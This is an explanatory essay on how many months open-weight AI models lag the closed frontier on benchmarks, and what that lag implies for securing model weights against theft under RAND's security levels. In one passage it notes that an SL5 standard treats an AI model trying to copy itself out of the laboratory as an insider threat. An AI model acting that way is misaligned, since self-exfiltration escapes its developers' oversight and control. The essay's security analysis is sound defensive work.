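# How far open-weight AI models trail the closed frontier, and what that leaves for security to protect

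## The argument that public models limit what security can protect

Developers of large AI models let the public use them in one of two ways. Some, such as Anthropic, keep their models closed, meaning that they run them on computers they control and sell access as a service. Others, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests in which the most capable models have consistently been closed and the leading open-weight models have trailed them. The length of that delay matters for security because guarding a closed model against thieves may achieve less if something nearly as good is free to download.

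### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. The developer first chooses an architecture, which is the layout of the model's calculation. A training program then adjusts the numbers in that layout, using an enormous body of data, until the output is good. Training produces a file of these numbers. For a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, the file is terabytes in size.

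Nearly all the expense goes into producing the weights, and using them is cheap by comparison. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI developers could protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the study, someone who holds the weights needs only two more things: computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the money reported for training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

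So a thief who copies the weight file gets the product of all that spending at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with stealing a training method, which is useful only to a thief who also has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Someone with the weight file can run the model, or adapt it with further training, without doing any research.

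The same property makes release permanent. A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards, or withdraw the model, because every request passes through its own machines. It loses this control over requests once people run downloaded weights themselves. Some safeguards remain in the weights, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But AISI notes that someone with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. The developer can take down the download page, but copies people have already downloaded will still work.

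A leak has the same effect as a release. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, or two if counted more loosely. It cites press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

(Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reserves "open-source" for models whose developers also publish the code and the training process. For a thief's purposes the weights are what counts.)

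### What weight security is for

Weight security means the measures that keep outsiders and insiders from copying a closed model's weights. To work out what this requires, the RAND team interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They then estimated which attackers could carry out each one. From this they built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

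| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but starts with access) |
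| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations in the top category. The requirements also become much more demanding. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying hard, and at SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires storing the weights on a network isolated from the outside world, except where the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that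 nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

Later work still uses these levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework in July 2026 without changing the definitions of the levels or the attackers, but they renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to make room for a parallel scale for research know-how. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's definition of SL5 and has begun to turn it into specifications for buildings, chips, staff vetting and suppliers. The March 2026 draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

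Measures of this kind cost money and slow research down, so it is reasonable to ask what they buy.

### The argument in steps

RAND leaves one group of models out of its study. Once a developer has made a model public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. Hardly anyone would dispute that. The argument about open-weight models stretches the same thought from a copy of the *same* model to a different model that is *equally capable*:

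1. Whatever level of capability a closed model reaches, some open-weight model reaches it a number of months later.
2. A thief can use a downloaded model as well as a stolen one of the same capability.
3. So stealing a closed model puts the thief ahead of the public for those months at most.
4. The value of weight security lies in denying thieves that advantage.
5. So weight security protects those months at most, and only at the few developers whose models are ahead of every open-weight one.

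Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, so the weight falls on the other three.

Researchers can measure the lag in step 1 by testing closed and open-weight models on the same tasks and counting the months between their release dates.

Step 2 depends on whether a public model is a good enough substitute for a stolen one, and a lag measured in months can't establish that. Two models with equal scores may differ in ways the tests don't measure. A thief may also want more than the use of the model, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. And a developer's best model may be unreleased, so public comparisons wouldn't cover it. But downloading a public model is legal, takes an afternoon and carries no risk of discovery, so a thief might well settle for a slightly worse model.

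Step 4 is partly a judgement about what security is for. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect against sabotage as well as theft, and to cover research code and model inputs and outputs as well as the weights. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat, and much the same defences would help against it. A developer could want strong security for any of these reasons even if open-weight models were only a week behind.

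The numbered steps also leave out the assumption that the delay would be about the same however good security was. It might not be. If thieves could take closed models at will, some of the stolen weights would presumably be made public or reach companies that publish open-weight models, and the delay would shrink. In that case, the delay we observe is partly a result of the security whose value we are trying to work out, and it would be a mistake to conclude from a short delay that security can be lax.

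Finally, step 5 gives a number of months but not their value. "Hardly worth the trouble" follows from "a few months at most" only if a few months don't matter much, which is far from obvious. AISI describes the same interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before comparable hacking ability becomes available without safeguards.

The clause about the few developers at the front deserves more attention than it usually gets. If step 2 holds and a company's best model is worse than the best open-weight one, a thief has no reason to steal it, so the company's weight security protects no months of lead.

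### Lag, score gap and protected margin

There are two ways to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and people easily confuse them. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model reaching it. The *score gap* is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day.

An invented example shows how they diverge. On 1 January the best closed model scores 100 on a test, and closed models then gain 2 points a month. Open-weight models follow the same path five months later. On 1 June the closed developers double their pace to 4 points a month. Open-weight models keep gaining 2 a month because they are still repeating the closed models' earlier, slower progress.

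| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 5 months |
| 1 October | 126 | 108 | 18 points | 5 months |

On a chart with time along the bottom, the score gap is the vertical distance between the two curves, and the lag is the horizontal distance. The score gap equals the lag multiplied by the average pace of closed models over the lag period. In the example, the score gap nearly doubles because closed models were improving faster. The lag is still five months, since closed models passed 108 on 1 May and open-weight models passed it exactly five months later. Headlines saying that the gap has widened and that open models are as close as ever could therefore both be true.

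A third quantity, the *protected margin*, is the one that matters for security. It is the time during which a stolen closed model would be better than anything the thief could download. Suppose someone steals the model that scores 126 on 1 October. If open-weight models stay five months behind, one of them reaches 126 on 1 March, and the margin is five months. If they instead keep improving by 2 points a month, they need nine months to close the 18-point gap. In the first case, a thief who waits until 1 January to copy the same model gets only two months.

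So the lag describes how long open-weight models took to catch up in the past, while the margin depends on how long they will take in the future. The two are equal when the lag holds steady and the theft happens on the day the model reaches its level. "Those months" in the numbered argument must therefore refer to a future lag, but every measurement is of a past one. AISI gives a similar warning about its own figures, which it does not regard as predicting whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in closed models' hacking ability.

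Real progress also comes in steps, so the lag depends on when it is measured. If an open-weight model released on 1 June matches the closed models of 1 January, the lag at release is five months. If no better open model has come out by 1 September, the current lag is eight months. A quoted lag is one of these or an average, and it's worth checking which. In the charts of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI instead counts the months from each leading closed model to the first open model that matches or beats its score. It marks closed models without a match separately, since their lag is not over yet. An average over the completed pairs therefore leaves out some models whose lag may turn out to be the longest.

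### The evidence that bears on the argument

Most of the evidence concerns step 1. Public benchmark indices combine a model's results on many published tests into a single score, which allows comparisons of many models over a long period. But developers can train towards published tests, and AISI suspects that developers behind the front do this more than the leaders, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public, are a check on that. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, come closest to measuring what outsiders fear from a theft, though the results may not carry over to other abilities. As of October 2026, the summaries on *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, give estimates of the lag from about four months on general capability to six or seven on hacking. AISI's estimate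 for hacking, from July, is four to seven months.

Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. Comparing it with GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model from Z.ai, gives only one case, which can't establish an average lag but does show what a lag amounts to for a capability that people worry about.

Determining whether security affects the lag requires evidence on how open-weight developers keep up. They may use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. RAND lists distillation as an attack, so if open-weight developers rely on it, part of the lag already depends on how well closed developers guard access to their models. Little can be measured directly about how a lead of a few months affects the number of leading developers or the pressure to race, so those effects have to be calculated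 from assumptions.

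## Lags measured on public benchmark indices

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (29 May 2026) gives the most fully documented estimate of the lag in general ability. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A stricter way of counting, applied to the same scores, gives six months. The value of security depends on how many months the lag lasts, so it is worth going through the calculation to see why the two counts differ.

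The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It adjusts for some benchmarks being harder than others, so two models' scores can be compared even if nobody has run them on exactly the same tests. The units mean nothing by themselves. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

### How Epoch AI counts the months

Epoch AI took the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026 one at a time and did the same thing for each:

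1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that day.
2. Look back through the models that have held the record, and find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model.
3. Count the days since then.

The lag is the average of these daily counts. One advantage of counting daily is that a long wait for the next good open model raises the average before the wait ends, whereas an average over AISI's completed pairs leaves out the unfinished wait.

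Deciding when one model is "significantly better" than another is delicate because ECI scores are estimates, and slightly different benchmark results would have produced slightly different scores. To measure this uncertainty, Epoch drew results at random from its full dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next. The resulting dataset, called a bootstrap sample, contains some results several times and others not at all. Epoch refitted the index on the sample to give every model a new score, and repeated the procedure for many samples. It counted the open model as having caught up with the older record holder if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

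This rule is generous, since an open model can lose in 94 refits out of 100 and still count as level. Noisier scores also shorten the measured lag, because a weaker model wins more refits by luck. An open model with few published results may therefore look closer to the frontier than it would after thorough testing. Epoch reports that the average lag rises from four months to six if an open model has to beat the closed model on the central estimates.

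But it's risky to rely on the central estimates alone, because a change of less than a point in the underlying scores can move the lag by months. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 in Epoch AI's May table, just under GPT-5's 150.00. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so on the strict rule GLM-5.1 was 243 days behind. With a tenth of a point more, it would have passed GPT-5. The first closed model ahead of it would then have been GPT-5 Pro, from October, and the lag would have been 182 days. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September, the same model has 150.85, which is above both, and the lag drops to 140 days. Averaging over many days and several open models smooths out some of this variation.

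### What eight points amounts to in months

Epoch AI also found an average score gap of 8 points over the same days, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. It compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The lag should equal the score gap divided by the pace at which closed models improve. Epoch AI estimates that pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier Epoch estimate was about 15. At those rates, closed models take 6.9 and 6.4 months respectively to gain 8 points, so the score gap implies a lag of six to seven months, not four. Even a 7-point gap, the bottom of the interval, implies a lag of more than five and a half months at the faster pace.

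The 5% rule explains most of the mismatch. Epoch calculated the 8-point score gap by subtracting one central estimate from another, with no allowance for uncertainty. The strict six-month lag also ignores uncertainty, so it should roughly match the gap, and it does. At 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points. The four-month lag counts uncertainty in the open model's favor. Four months of progress is only 4.7 points, so the rule in effect disregards about 3 of the 8 points.

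Four months is a suitable answer to how long ago the closed frontier was clearly ahead of today's best open model. Six months seems more appropriate for judging the value of weight security, because a thief gets the stolen model's real advantage whether or not it is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the best guess at that advantage is the difference between the central estimates. The generous rule also makes the protected margin look thinner by counting doubtful cases as ties.

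Epoch also thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

### The lag of one model, Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. When it came out on 20 April 2026 it had the highest score of any open model in Epoch AI's table. These are the scores around it:

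| Model | Released | ECI score | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (closed) | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 146.92–157.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 150.79–161.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 155.79–167.47 |

K2.6 beats GPT-5 Pro and loses to Gemini 3 Pro, so the closed frontier passed its level on 18 November 2025. From then to 20 April is 153 days, or five months, and that is K2.6's lag at release. If no better open model came, the current lag had reached 191 days, more than six months, by the end of Epoch's window on 28 May. (DeepSeek released V4 Pro four days after K2.6, but it had no ECI score in May, and its score in September was lower than K2.6's.)

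Five months is the shortest lag the table supports, before allowing for error. Closed models improve in jumps, and K2.6 was better than a model 195 days old but worse than the next one, which was 153 days old. Nearly everyone dates K2.6's level from the later model, which treats K2.6 as if it had matched that model.

The error ranges for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap almost completely. But K2.6's range also overlaps that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores nearly 8 points higher, so overlap alone doesn't show that two models are level. The ranges are wide partly because the whole scale can shift between refits, moving all the models together. Epoch compares two models within the same refit so that this shared movement doesn't add to the uncertainty about which is better. The ranges in its September table are much narrower, and those for K2.6 (149.37 to 152.57) and Gemini 3 Pro (151.28 to 155.05)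 still overlap, but only by about a point.

If K2.6 wins often enough to count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, its lag at release is measured from the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and falls from 153 days to 130. If it also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag is measured from 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and falls to 74 days. Each additional tie shortens the lag by weeks, which is how the 5% rule can take two months off the average.

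The September scores also show that lags and score gaps can respond very differently to new data. K2.6 fell slightly, to 151.00, and GPT-5.5 Pro rose to 161.71, so the gap between them widened from 7.75 points to 10.7. K2.6's lag at release stayed at 153 days because its score was still between those of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

Someone who stole Gemini 3 Pro on the day it came out would have wanted to know how long it would stay better than any open-weight model. By the September scores, neither K2.6, released in April, nor Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did, with a score of 157.33, and Epoch AI lists its release date as 16 July 2026. That is 240 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, or nearly eight months, and the gap is longer if K3's weights appeared after the model did. (Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max matched Gemini 3 Pro in May, but Alibaba has usually offered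 its Max models only as a service.) Gemini 3 Pro therefore gives a lag of five months measured back from K2.6 and a protected margin of nearly eight months measured forward to K3. The lag is shorter because K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro but still scored below it.

This is one model and the scores are uncertain, so the eight-month figure shouldn't replace the average. But a lag measured at release understates the margin, because open models have just improved at that point.

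### Other counts of the same lag

Several other people have measured the lag in months using indices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used its Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. For each major open release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. This method makes no allowance for error, so it resembles Epoch's strict rule.

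His figures for 3 December 2026 show why it matters whether a quoted lag is the lag at release or the current one:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the world by this measure, scored 337, while the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Within a single month, K3.1 Pro could correctly be described as either two or three months behind. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was about six months behind. Only K3.1 Pro's lag matters for the thief in the argument, because a thief in one country can download a model made in another.

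Raschka's figures for how far earlier models lagged at release go up and down. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), gives a longer series of lags. It uses a different Artificial Analysis product, the Intelligence Index, in the version current in June 2026. The series covers the 23 of 324 open models that scored higher than every earlier open model, and gives each one's lag at release. The longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, the best open model when yaroslavvb took the data on 17 June, was 3.4 months behind.

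Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based its lag estimate on task length rather than a benchmark index. The first edition of its *State of Open Source AI*, published in July 2026, put the performance gap at 3%, which is a difference in scores, not time. For the second edition, in September, Mozilla fitted curves to data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the fit put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could by then handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours.

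That is close to Epoch's four months, and Tom's Hardware presents the two figures as agreeing. They support each other less than they seem to, because Epoch's figure is four months only under the generous rule. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

The rest of the fit is harder to believe. Mozilla calculated that the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would advance as far in one month as closed models did in 5.5 ÷ 3.9 = 1.4 months. The lag would shrink by 0.4 months every month and reach zero in a little under eleven months, around the summer of 2027. The same rates imply that the lag was over nine months in September 2025, far more than Epoch found for the period up to October 2025, although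 the two measure different things. It seems more likely that the fitted rates are wrong, or hold only briefly, than that open models will overtake closed ones on this schedule.

### A forecast that the lag would reach zero

In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and predicted when it would close (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026.

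The post's title was not entirely serious. In the second half, Dborin repeats the exercise for all 18 Artificial Analysis measures and averages the results. The trend line for the average lag is almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Coding explains much of the difference between the two results. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to a month or two, while the lag grew moderately on most of the other measures. Dborin concludes that the forecast depends on the measure used.

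(The 18 measures aren't independent of each other. Four of them are themselves indices, including the headline one, and several tests appear in two versions. So the flat average is an average of overlapping things. It's still better protected against one unusual benchmark than the headline index is.)

Raschka put the best open model's lag at 93 days, in a piece published on the day Dborin's trend line was due to reach zero. The test is imperfect because Raschka used the Progress Index, while Dborin had extrapolated the Intelligence Index. No one could simply have extended Dborin's chart, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests behind the Intelligence Index in September. But the same company produces both indices, and both try to measure overall ability. It would be surprising if open models had drawn level on the Intelligence Index while a closed model led by 31 points on the Progress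 Index. Dborin's forecast almost certainly failed. The flat average of five months didn't do especially well either, since it is noticeably longer than 93 days.

The September change also shows that a score gap means little without the version of the index. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 in July and 2 points behind on 1 September. On the new version, K3 scored 44 and the closed leader, by then Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53. The gap grew from 2 points to 9 partly because of the new tests and partly because of the new competitor, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

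### Whether the lag is getting shorter

Epoch AI's successive headline figures seem to show open models rapidly catching up with closed ones, then stopping in 2025. In November 2024 Ben Cottier, who led Epoch's first report on the subject, told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind. Epoch put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026.

The drop from a year to three months is mostly a change of method. The 2024 report worked benchmark by benchmark, and Epoch AI later summarised its results as a lag of 6 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The October 2025 estimate used the ECI and covered the period since January 2023, so it included most of the same months in which the earlier report had found a lag of a year. Open models can't have been both twelve months and three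 months behind in early 2024. (It's true that DeepSeek-R1 brought open models much closer in January 2025. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, Epoch had found the best open model 29 percentage points behind OpenAI's o1. R1 came within 2 points of the new leader, o3-mini.)

Estimates of the lag for Llama 3.1 405B range from zero to about 16 months, depending on the method. According to the report that TIME covered, the model took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI rated the model on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama 3.1 405B was released, which implies no lag. Unlike the other two estimates, the 16-month figure measures how long one particular closed model stayed ahead of open models.

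The small rise from three months to four also doesn't establish that the lag grew. The unrounded figure for October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so four months is well inside it. Epoch had also changed how it averaged. In 2025 it averaged over score levels, measuring how long after closed models the open ones reached each level, and in 2026 it averaged over days. The lag in months and the gap in points are even harder to reconcile in the older estimate than in the newer one. Epoch put the gap at 7 points, which with a lag of 3.5 months would require closed models to gain 24 points a year.

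The best evidence for a shrinking lag is therefore yaroslavvb's series, which uses one index and one rule throughout and falls from 9.8 months to between 2 and 3.5. The rule counts back from an open model's release date to the release of the first closed model with at least the same score. As a check, the last column below is calculated by applying this rule to the table of ECI scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026. The middle column comes from the two people who used Artificial Analysis indices.

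| Open-weight model | Lag at release, Artificial Analysis indices | Lag at release, ECI central estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 2.3 months (Raschka) | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 months (Raschka) | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | 6.9 months |
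| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 3.1 months (Raschka) | 4.4 months |

In yaroslavvb's series, DeepSeek V3 has the widest lag and V4 Pro the narrowest, but on the ECI V3 has the narrowest and V4 Pro the widest. Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that open models were close behind in 2024 and have since fallen further back.

That conclusion would be no safer than the other one, because it rests on six selected models and the ECI column is as fragile as the strict rule. V4 Pro is 8.5 months behind because it scored 0.8 points less than GPT-5, a gap well within the error. Epoch also uses the model's release date, which may be earlier than the release of the weights. The Intelligence Index is less reliable for old models, as yaroslavvb points out. Its tests are hard enough for the models of 2026, so everything from 2023 scores near the bottom and the order there is noisy. He had to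 leave out one early model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above open models that were clearly stronger. DeepSeek V3 is more recent, but the late 2024 peak from which the decline is measured may still be partly due to tests designed for much better models.

The measured lag also depends on which skills an index tests. Dborin's breakdown suggests that open models have caught up a great deal in coding and rather little elsewhere, so the lag will shrink faster on an index with more coding. Other results fit this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model only two months older. On a test of visual reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind in September 2026. A thief who wanted a stolen model mainly for coding would therefore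 gain less than the average lag implies, while one who wanted it for other tasks might gain more.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but its size is somewhat more certain. Open models that led other open models on at least one of these indices when released in 2026 were then about two to eight and a half months behind the closed frontier. The two longest lags, for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both based on ECI scores less than a point below GPT-5's, and the rest are under seven months. The current lag exceeds the lag at release when the next good open model is slow to arrive.

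## Lags measured on held-out tests

Those indices are based largely on public tests, which is partly why Epoch AI suspected that its four-month figure was too low. Held-out tests do give a longer lag. The fullest comparison, a 2026 study on the discussion forum LessWrong titled *How far behind are open models?*, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on held-out ones.

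### How a public test can flatter open models

Questions from public benchmarks spread across the web, where developers collect their training text, so a model can learn some of the answers without anyone intending it. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) think it likely that developers have trained on many of the test sets. They say this is one reason scores climb to the maximum and the field keeps needing new tests.

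A developer can also practise for a test without copying it. Much of today's training uses reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic check on the result. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the developers behind them, often in China, buy these environments later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index that someone can turn into an environment or imitate with one.

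All this makes the lag look shorter only if trailing developers do more of it than the leaders, as AISI suspects. Lambert presumes, but hasn't measured, that Chinese developers do slightly more of it because they benefit from looking close behind the best closed models. He also thinks it would be naive to attribute the Chinese models' success to it.

Artificial Analysis was worried enough about gaming to change its Intelligence Index. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of held-out tests to 40%. In version 5, from late October, they have 60%. The gap between the leader and the strongest open model grew from 3 points to 12 with that version, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report. (Both figures presumably count Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a week later.)

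A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the extra 9 points is due to secrecy, because version 5 also changed the difficulty and subject of the tasks. The two tests that the report singles out as the ones where K3.1 Pro was furthest behind are both public, going by the weights that Artificial Analysis publishes. K3.1 Pro scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, and 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. Isolating the effect of secrecy requires applying one method to public and held-out tests over the same period, which is roughly what the LessWrong study did.

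### Seventeen benchmarks in two groups

The study uses nine public benchmarks and eight held-out ones. The team behind it, who also run one of the held-out tests, checked where each benchmark's scores came from:

| Where the scores come from | Public | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator ran every model | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
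| Mostly so, with a real caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Largely reported or submitted by others, or not comparable | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model reached each threshold to when the first open model did. If the same two models set the times for several thresholds on one benchmark, only one counted. This gave about 110 gaps. The team drew one smoothed curve through the gaps for the public tests and another through those for the held-out tests.

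No benchmark covers every model, so the first model recorded at a given score may not have been the first able to reach it. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 review the gap at each score level and reject it if an untested model would probably have changed it substantially. They then reviewed the decisions themselves and restored some of the rejected gaps. The selection of the 110 gaps therefore depends partly on judgement, though the team published the reasons for each decision.

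Using the midpoint of each range, the lag is nine months on held-out tests and five on public ones, so public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since, whereas yaroslavvb's series shows a decline. The team takes the lack of shared benchmarks between the two groups as some support for the trend. But the same models set the times in both groups, so an unusually good open release like R1 would shorten both lags.

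The held-out tests differ from the public ones in content as well as secrecy, so some of the factor of two may come from the kind of task. The public tests are mostly school and university exams, with some coding, whereas the held-out ones include visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) and odd machine-learning problems (WeirdML). All three benchmarks that the team classes as "reasoning" are held-out, and that category has a clearly longer lag than the others. The team thinks secrecy is probably the more important factor but doesn't have enough data to say much about categories.

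### The date of a gap, and levels nobody has matched

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same performance levels 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. That gap can be assigned to September 2024, as the time that o1-preview's level stayed exclusive to closed models, or to January 2025, as the age of the level that R1 had just matched.

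The choice matters because some gaps haven't closed yet. Suppose we measure on 1 June how long open models took to match the levels that closed models reached on 1 February. Only gaps of four months or less could have closed by then, so the average completed gap would be at most four months, even if open models were typically two years behind. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this problem by grouping gaps by the release date of the open model that closed them, so a long gap counts in full once it closes.

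A gap doesn't count until an open model closes it, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for strange machine-learning tasks, shows how much this can hide. Each run allows five attempts and counts the best, and the score is the average of about five runs per task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) gives results for models going back to GPT-4. Meta's Llama 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 came closer to OpenAI's o1 models but didn't match them, and neither did a revised R1 in May 2025 or the Chinese models that followed it. Eleven months after o1-preview, that gap was still open. R1 therefore closed a 4.3-month gap on some rungs of some benchmarks, while a gap on WeirdML that had opened at the same time lasted at least another seven months.

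The backward-looking figure also differs from the lag at release. When a reader of the LessWrong study asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, the team answered that the model had closed a gap open for about ten months, but was not itself that far behind. An open model that makes a big jump passes several levels at once, including some that closed models reached long before. In a hypothetical case the team discussed, a single DeepSeek model would have closed one set of gaps after five months and another after eight or nine.

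The team's summary that open models perform like the closed models of eight to ten months ago is a little misleading, because the newest closed model that open models match may be younger than that. For judging weight security, however, the length of the gaps is more useful than that model's age, since it equals the protected margin if a model is stolen on the day it reaches its level.

### Errors in both directions

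Most of the known errors in the held-out lags make them too long. Testers don't want to send held-out questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Bugs at those companies sometimes make an open model perform worse, which lowers its score. WeirdML, METR's time horizons and FrontierMath all use such hosts. Careful testers compare several hosts, but a small loss of quality is hard to spot.

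Chance also affects the measured lag. A model that would average 48% over many runs may score 51% once and be recorded as the first to reach 50%. Benchmark teams usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances at an early lucky score. The measured lag also grows when nobody tests an open model that would have reached a rung, unless the team notices and drops the rung. The same reader pointed out that METR hadn't evaluated a Chinese model since Kimi K2.

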